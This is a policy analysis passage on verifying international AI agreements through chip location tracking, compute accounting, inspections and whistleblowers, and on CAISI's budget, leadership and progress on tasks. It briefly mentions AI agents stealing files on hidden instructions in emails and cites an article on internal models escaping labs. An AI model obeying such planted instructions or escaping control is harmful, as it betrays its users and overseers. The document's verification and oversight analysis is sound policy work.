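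Nvidia's own product is stronger evidence than either statement. In December 2025, the company announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips. According to TechInformed, the software can estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald also report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. This suggests that the basic technique works on chips already in use, though not that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

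Nvidia describes its software as optional. An honest customer might install it to manage equipment, but a smuggler would not. To catch smugglers, Nvidia or BIS would have to make the check compulsory and treat a missing response as a warning sign.

China has raised the opposite concern. Its cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors, according to The American Bazaar. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that owners would be able to see and control the location software, and that the Act doesn't require a remote "kill switch". That should reassure an honest owner about sabotage, but a Chinese customer might still not want an American company to know where the chips are.

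### Counting what the chips compute

Checking where chips are would do little to verify compliance with a treaty that lets each state keep its chips but limits how it uses them. Inspectors would need a record of what the chips computed.

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40% of that rate in practice. Ten thousand chips then perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the state AI laws start to apply, would take them 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

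| Number of chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Longest gap between inspections to catch the run before it is half finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1.5 days |

Quarterly inspections would be enough for the site with 10,000 chips, but the owner of the site with 100,000 could finish three forbidden runs between visits and show inspectors only permitted work. The largest data centers would therefore need continuous monitoring. Even the 60–90 day wait in Dario Amodei's plan would leave time for two or three such runs on 100,000 chips.

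These intervals would also shrink as technology improved. Chips twice as fast would halve them, and better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An agreement would need a way to update its limits without renegotiating the whole treaty.

A state could also divide the work among several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could together finish the run in 29 days, while each performed only 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors who applied the limit to each site separately would find no violation, so they would have to total the computing across all of the state's sites and check whether the sites were working on the same model. During training, the sites would normally need to exchange large amounts of data, which slows the work and gives inspectors network traffic to look for.

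Small measurement errors can also hide a large project. If a state had a million chips and inspectors could measure their use only to within 5%, they might miss the equivalent of 50,000 chips, which could finish a 10²⁶ run in about 58 days. Better meters would help, but inspectors would also need to know how much electricity each kind of AI work should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

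Inspectors who know how much computing took place still don't know what it was for. An owner could claim that a secret training run was ordinary customer service. Inspectors could test the claim by rerunning a small part of the declared work on a separate set of chips that both sides trust. For example, they could split a declared run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 equal pieces and choose 30 at random. Rerunning those 30 on 1,000 trusted chips would take about nine days. If the owner had faked a tenth of all the pieces, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

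Inspectors who choose a fake piece to rerun may not recognize it as fake. Two runs of the same AI program can give slightly different answers even when nobody is cheating, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to stay within that tolerance. The owner might also write code that passes the rerun while hiding forbidden work, and nobody yet has a reliable test for such code.

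### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. The table also lists on-site inspections, which would support several of these layers.

| Method | Does it exist? | Who would build or run it | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions are common, but weak against a determined state | Chip designers and factories | Hide a flaw in chips it makes, or keep using older ones |
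| Network taps that record data passing between chips | Suitable devices may need designing, and the analysis is unsolved | A supplier whose devices both sides can inspect | Disguise the data, or keep secret work inside machines the taps don't cover |
| Sensors such as power meters, with trusted chips to rerun work | Meters exist, but the complete method doesn't | Both states, or an international agency | Declare fake work that passes the rerun |
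| On-site inspections | Yes | BIS for exports, or an international agency for a treaty | Show replicas, or move equipment before a visit |
| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | Governments or an international agency | Employ a few loyal people and threaten the rest |
| Staff interviews | Could start soon | Inspectors | Coach staff on what to say |
| National intelligence | Yes | Each state's spy agencies | Hide the project, or dismiss the evidence as invented |

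Some researchers want to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case that would reveal or respond to tampering. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could check that the chip was following agreed rules without sending the owner's data to anyone. It could also measure its own location and report only that it was in a permitted area.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, is more cautious about existing hardware. Its study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says chips such as the H100 appear to stop users from reinstalling old firmware, but this protection probably isn't secure enough. If so, a strict system might have to wait until new chips had replaced the old ones. The institute also expected delay-based tracking to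 take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald now think about one year would be enough, and the prototypes support their estimate for export controls. A treaty would need a tougher version, because a state can spend far more on evasion than a smuggling ring can.

The case for using several layers depends on how independent they are. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and spies together, and one hidden data center could escape all the devices. If the three methods that depend on people always failed together, and so did the three that depend on devices, the chance of escape would rise to 25%.

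In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on checks at declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began to assess all the information it had about a country's nuclear abilities. For AI, inspectors could similarly compare chip sales, power use, satellite images and statements from staff, and investigate any inconsistencies.

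### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by August 2. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signatories.

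The signatories worried that AI systems would speed up the development of better AI, and that no company or country could slow down alone without falling behind. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a collective slowdown would need a way for each participant to check that the others were keeping their promises. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed work on tools for such checks and said the world might eventually need to pace AI progress.

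The letter shows that many people inside the leading companies want a slowdown to be possible, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can verify one. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in their checks, but say that until researchers make substantial progress, others could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes people who talk.

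Secrecy makes verification technically harder, because a monitor that can prove what a data center computed might also reveal a company's best model or a military project. One answer is to analyze the data inside a sealed device that reports only whether the work followed the rules. Each state would have to trust that device, so it would want to inspect the design closely for hidden flaws. But its rival would learn the same design and might find a way to defeat the device. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could concentrate power, especially if whoever runs the monitors could use them to shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

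The United States and China also have little trust in each other. American officials can choose Nvidia to run the landmark servers for export checks, but China would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty. An American location feature also couldn't be used to check data centers full of Huawei chips. Beijing called the latest US chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

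Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a chance to test tools that a treaty might later need. Export controls do let engineers test the tools, but using them first to keep chips away from China could make Chinese officials less willing to accept them. Baker and colleagues suggest an incentive that could make China more willing. If the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might be able to replace some country-wide bans with narrower limits, and China could gain access to more chips in return for inspections.

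Governments could test verification before negotiating any of this. The institutes that already run joint model tests could try to account for a month of computing at one data center while a separate team tried to hide forbidden training runs there. Two allied countries could do this with existing power meters, network records and a small set of trusted chips. The number of hidden runs the institutes missed would be better evidence of whether verification is feasible than another estimate of how many years the technology will take to develop.

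## Staffing, funding and checking progress

Even a one-month trial of inspections at a single data center would need engineers who know AI chips, trusted computers to rerun the center's computations, and officials with permission to enter the building. Model tests, standards and audits need similar resources. In the United States, most of the civilian work falls to CAISI, which had $10 million for fiscal year 2026 and has had three leaders since April.

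### What the work requires

Specialists are probably the hardest resource for a government to get. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so a senior researcher who moved to the government could give up more than $750,000 a year. Some researchers also own shares in the companies whose models they would have to test.

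The Federation of American Scientists points out that many senior people in industry have looked for university jobs at much lower pay because they want more freedom in their research. A public institute could attract the same people by letting them publish. CAISI lost some of that appeal in June, when officials told it to stop publishing its model reports.

CAISSI also seeks experts outside ordinary hiring. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites them to apply as guest researchers as well as federal employees. Executive Order 14409 told the Office of Personnel Management to create more ways to hire cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force program.

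Computing for evaluations costs millions of dollars a year, even for an institute that never trains a large model. If an institute with a $10 million budget employs 25 specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each and spends $3 million on computing, it has $750,000 left for everything else, including cyber ranges that take months to build.

Weapons tests require secure rooms and staff with security clearances. CAISSI can borrow both from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, which saves money but makes its schedule depend on theirs.

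Funding has to be steady because few people will leave a good job for an office that might shrink next year. Congress sets NIST's budget annually. The executive branch then reviews how the agency plans to spend it (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). An institute also needs legal authority to insist on access or enough time for a test. It has to be independent of the companies it tests and of politicians who might prefer a different result.

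### CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | About $80 million a year (2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
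| Staff | A small office; the administration requested 34 more AI positions for fiscal 2027 | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 125 people, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
| Pay | Federal cap of about $195,000 for most staff (2025) | About £65,000–£145,000 in advertisements for technical jobs (2025) | EU civil service pay scales |
| Computing | Its own budget, plus other agencies' facilities | Priority access to national AI supercomputers (since 2023) | Can appoint outside experts to run evaluations |
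| Legal basis | A Commerce Department decision; no founding statute | Part of a government department; no founding statute | A Commission decision (January 2024) and the AI Act |

The top British salary is worth about as much as the US cap, so higher pay probably doesn't explain UK AISI's advantage. The institute can afford more people and has had a stable place in government since 2023. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but its headcount overstates its capacity for testing because many of its staff do other work.

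The one-eighth figure also understates the American effort. NIST had $56 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's share, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The NSA also spends money on AI, but its budget is classified.

In April, the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluations of American and foreign systems, and another $5 million would go to research on frontier models and "publishing of evaluations". Two months after the request, officials stopped the center from publishing.

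The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54%, to $854 million. According to House Science Committee figures, two-thirds of the reduction comes from one-time projects that Congress had added, and $175 million from closing a program for small manufacturers. Excluding both, the cut is about 15%. That could still hurt CAISI, which relies on other parts of NIST. For example, the center needs biologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and funding for biotechnology measurement would fall by a third, to $38 million.

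### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

In April, the center got a new director, who lost the job within days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head while still running the agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but hadn't done so by early November.

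Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved. On October 12, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

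On November 8, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change that The Information described, or a looser version of it. Neither article establishes that the three officials have formally changed jobs. In June 2025, NIST (2025) had told its advisers that the center would continue to operate within NIST.

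The administration cites coordination as its reason. A White House official said that problems working with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to White House decisions on AI. The Fable suspension supports this argument, because Anthropic says the center rated Fable's safeguards highly, while other officials judged the model too risky to leave on sale. But Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross before the suspension. If they accepted promptly, their involvement did not prevent the confusion.

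Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. But Cairncross, one of the White House officials due to oversee the center's staff, was among those who ordered the pause in the center's publications. The White House could coordinate the work without controlling the findings if it chose which models to test and set deadlines, while career scientists chose the methods, signed the report and recorded any changes that others requested.

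The center also has to stay independent of companies, which is difficult because it is industry's main contact in government and relies on developers for access. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That doesn't make the center biased toward OpenAI, but funding from Congress would be safer than funding from the companies.

### How agencies divide the work

The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in Executive Order 14409 and the lead agency for each. The table combines these with the agencies' other duties.

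| Body | Main work | Where it overlaps with others |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISSI | Tests models and writes voluntary guidance | The NSA also measures cyber capabilities |
| NSA | Leads the classified cyber benchmark and sets the threshold | CAISSI tests many of the same developers' models |
| CISA | Issues security orders to civilian agencies and helps protect state governments and essential services | The Treasury also collects information about AI threats |
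| Treasury | Leads the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and a framework for companies to disclose models | The NSA leads on access to models before release |
| White House offices | Advise on the threshold, coordinate agencies and oversee some CAISSI staff | The Commerce Department also oversees CAISSI |

The two threat-sharing projects are the clearest example of duplication. Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, is responsible for the Action Plan's information-sharing center, while the Treasury leads the order's clearinghouse. A power company that discovers an AI-assisted attack could reasonably report it to either. The agencies should offer a single place to report attacks and share the reports with each other.

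It is less clear that CAISI and the NSA should stop testing the same abilities. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduces the center's 2025 duties, which already included developing and running evaluations with defense and intelligence agencies. If the two teams chose their tasks separately and then compared results, each might catch the other's mistakes. If they used the same tasks, the second test would add little and take up part of a review limited to 30 days.

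Responsibility for data center security is also split among several agencies. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work on it with industry, although the Action Plan had already made a different group that included NIST responsible for related standards.

In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. Clayton, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Raman can now all claim some authority over CAISSI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) had recommended a simpler arrangement in which the center would lead the government's work on AI risks, and a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would settle national security questions between agencies.

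Agencies can still work well together when they have a specific product to deliver. CAISSI, the NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance on AI incidents together, so developers have one document to follow instead of three.

### Proposals for a stronger institution

| Proposal | Likely cost | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding statute for CAISSI | Up to $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | A later administration could not simply abolish the center | Congress would still have to provide the money each year |
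| A small national AI laboratory | A few tens of millions of dollars a year | It could pay more than the civil service | It could do only some of the Commerce Department's AI work |
| A full national AI laboratory | Perhaps $130 million a year | It could cover most of that work | It would take about 18 months to set up |
| A NIST foundation | No estimate | It could raise private money for fellowships and partnerships | It would not supply a large permanent staff, and donors might seek influence |

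On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, less than the administration's $27 million request. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

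The committee approved several related bills the same day. One would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. NIST could then become responsible for telling private companies about known AI vulnerabilities, a task the Action Plan did not assign to anyone.

To protect the center's findings, Congress would need to do more than write the center into law. It could also give the director a fixed term, limit how long officials can delay a report, and require the center to send its main findings to the relevant committees.

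The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development center. An outside organization, such as a university, would run the laboratory for the department under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Civil service rules would not apply to its hiring, so it could offer pay closer to industry levels.

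The smaller version would have dozens of researchers and support staff. For the larger one, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. Getting started is slow. The Commerce Department took 17 months to choose MITRE to run a cybersecurity center after announcing its plan in April 2013. At that pace, if the department began in January 2027, it would not sign a contract for an AI laboratory until mid-2028.

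Federal rules require an agency that sponsors an outside laboratory to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so the Commerce Department would still need a strong CAISSI. Supervision can also go wrong. After the Energy Department tightened its oversight of its laboratories, some people complained of micromanagement. Critics have also said that agencies renew contracts without properly considering alternatives and let laboratories drift beyond their original purpose. A laboratory that depends on one department for money is still subject to political pressure.

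The federation argues that existing centers don't meet the Commerce Department's needs. The Software Engineering Institute, for example, mainly serves the Defense Department, and the MITRE center concentrates on cybersecurity. That is a good reason not to give them all of CAISSI's work, but they could still build cyber ranges or check the NSA's benchmark. The quickest improvement would be to enlarge CAISSI and hire these centers for particular jobs. Congress could then decide whether a new laboratory was worth the time it would take to set up.

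### Five questions about a government task

Agencies often count meetings, announcements and drafts as progress. Five questions give a better idea of whether a task is done:

- Is one agency responsible for it?
- Does it have a deadline?
- Does it have its own money?
- Has the agency published a finished product?
- Has anyone used the product?

A finished product would be a final guideline or a report of results. Evidence of use might be a purchasing contract that requires the test or a developer's incident report that follows the government's guidance.

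The table applies these questions to eight tasks, using public evidence up to early December 2026. "None found" means no such evidence turned up, which does not prove that nothing happened.

| Task | Owner | Deadline | Money | Published product | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Action Plan:* guidelines for agencies that test AI | Yes, NIST | No | Part of NIST's AI budget | Partly: drafts on test methods | Partly: an agreement to support tests when agencies buy AI |
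| *Action Plan:* national security tests of frontier models | Yes, CAISSI | No | Part of the center's $10 million | Partly: mainly results for Chinese models | Unclear |
| *Action Plan:* tests of adversaries' AI | Yes, CAISSI | No | Part of the same $10 million | Yes: several assessments of Chinese models | None found |
| *Action Plan:* incident response standards | Yes, NIST | No | Part of NIST's budget | Partly: voluntary practices and a workshop report | None found |
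| *Action Plan:* chip location | No: shared by three bodies | No | None found | None found | None found |
| *Order 14409:* classified cyber benchmark | Yes, NSA | August 1, 2026 | Classified | Classified | Classified |
| *Order 14409:* voluntary review framework | Shared by several agencies | August 1, 2026; met | Existing budgets | No: finished but withheld | Partly: messages about trusted partners |
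| *Order 14409:* AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Yes, Treasury | July 2, 2026 | No specific request for fiscal 2027 | None found | None found |

None of the eight tasks passes all five tests. Most of the Action Plan's tasks have owners but no deadlines. The order's tasks have deadlines, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear how agencies will pay for new work such as the clearinghouse. A week after the clearinghouse deadline, the research service listed the task but didn't report whether the Treasury had finished it.

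Incident response shows how much work can separate a plan from a finished standard. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the Action Plan's instruction to NIST at a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people. NIST published the findings in November, but still listed updating its main guide on cyber incidents as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, organizations that deploy models, and users.

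The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more practical, but it leaves out actions an agent takes on an attacker's instructions, such as stealing files because of a hidden instruction in an email. The guidance is a useful early product, but NIST hasn't finished the broader task.

Publications also differ in how far they advance a task. In March 2026, NIST (2026) released a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a review of research. It sorts the problems into categories and records repeated calls for more guidance. The report is useful for deciding what guidance to write next, but agencies still need the guidance itself. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes six new task groups, one of which is working on an early draft of a testing standard. Forming the group is a reasonable start, but the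 standard still has to be finished.

The evaluation drafts are further along, because NIST has finished taking comments on both automated tests and the TEVV-Athlon framework. The center's agreement with the General Services Administration, listed by NIST, is one of the few signs that evaluation work may affect a government decision. Better evidence would be how many products the agency tested and whether any result changed what it bought.

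The withheld messages about trusted partners are better evidence that the voluntary review framework is in use than exists for most of the published guidance. But outsiders can't judge the framework's quality or tell whether officials apply it consistently.

The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their September safety commitment, according to ABC News. It could assign the monitoring to one agency and publish a date for the first review.

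Egan and colleagues recommend regular reports to Congress on emerging risks and policy options. Those reports could also include answers to the five questions for every task, with a reason for each missed deadline. For the classified benchmark, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) with the right clearance could check whether the NSA finished the work, whether it had enough money to do so, and who has used the benchmark. The inspector could publish the findings without revealing the test or the threshold.
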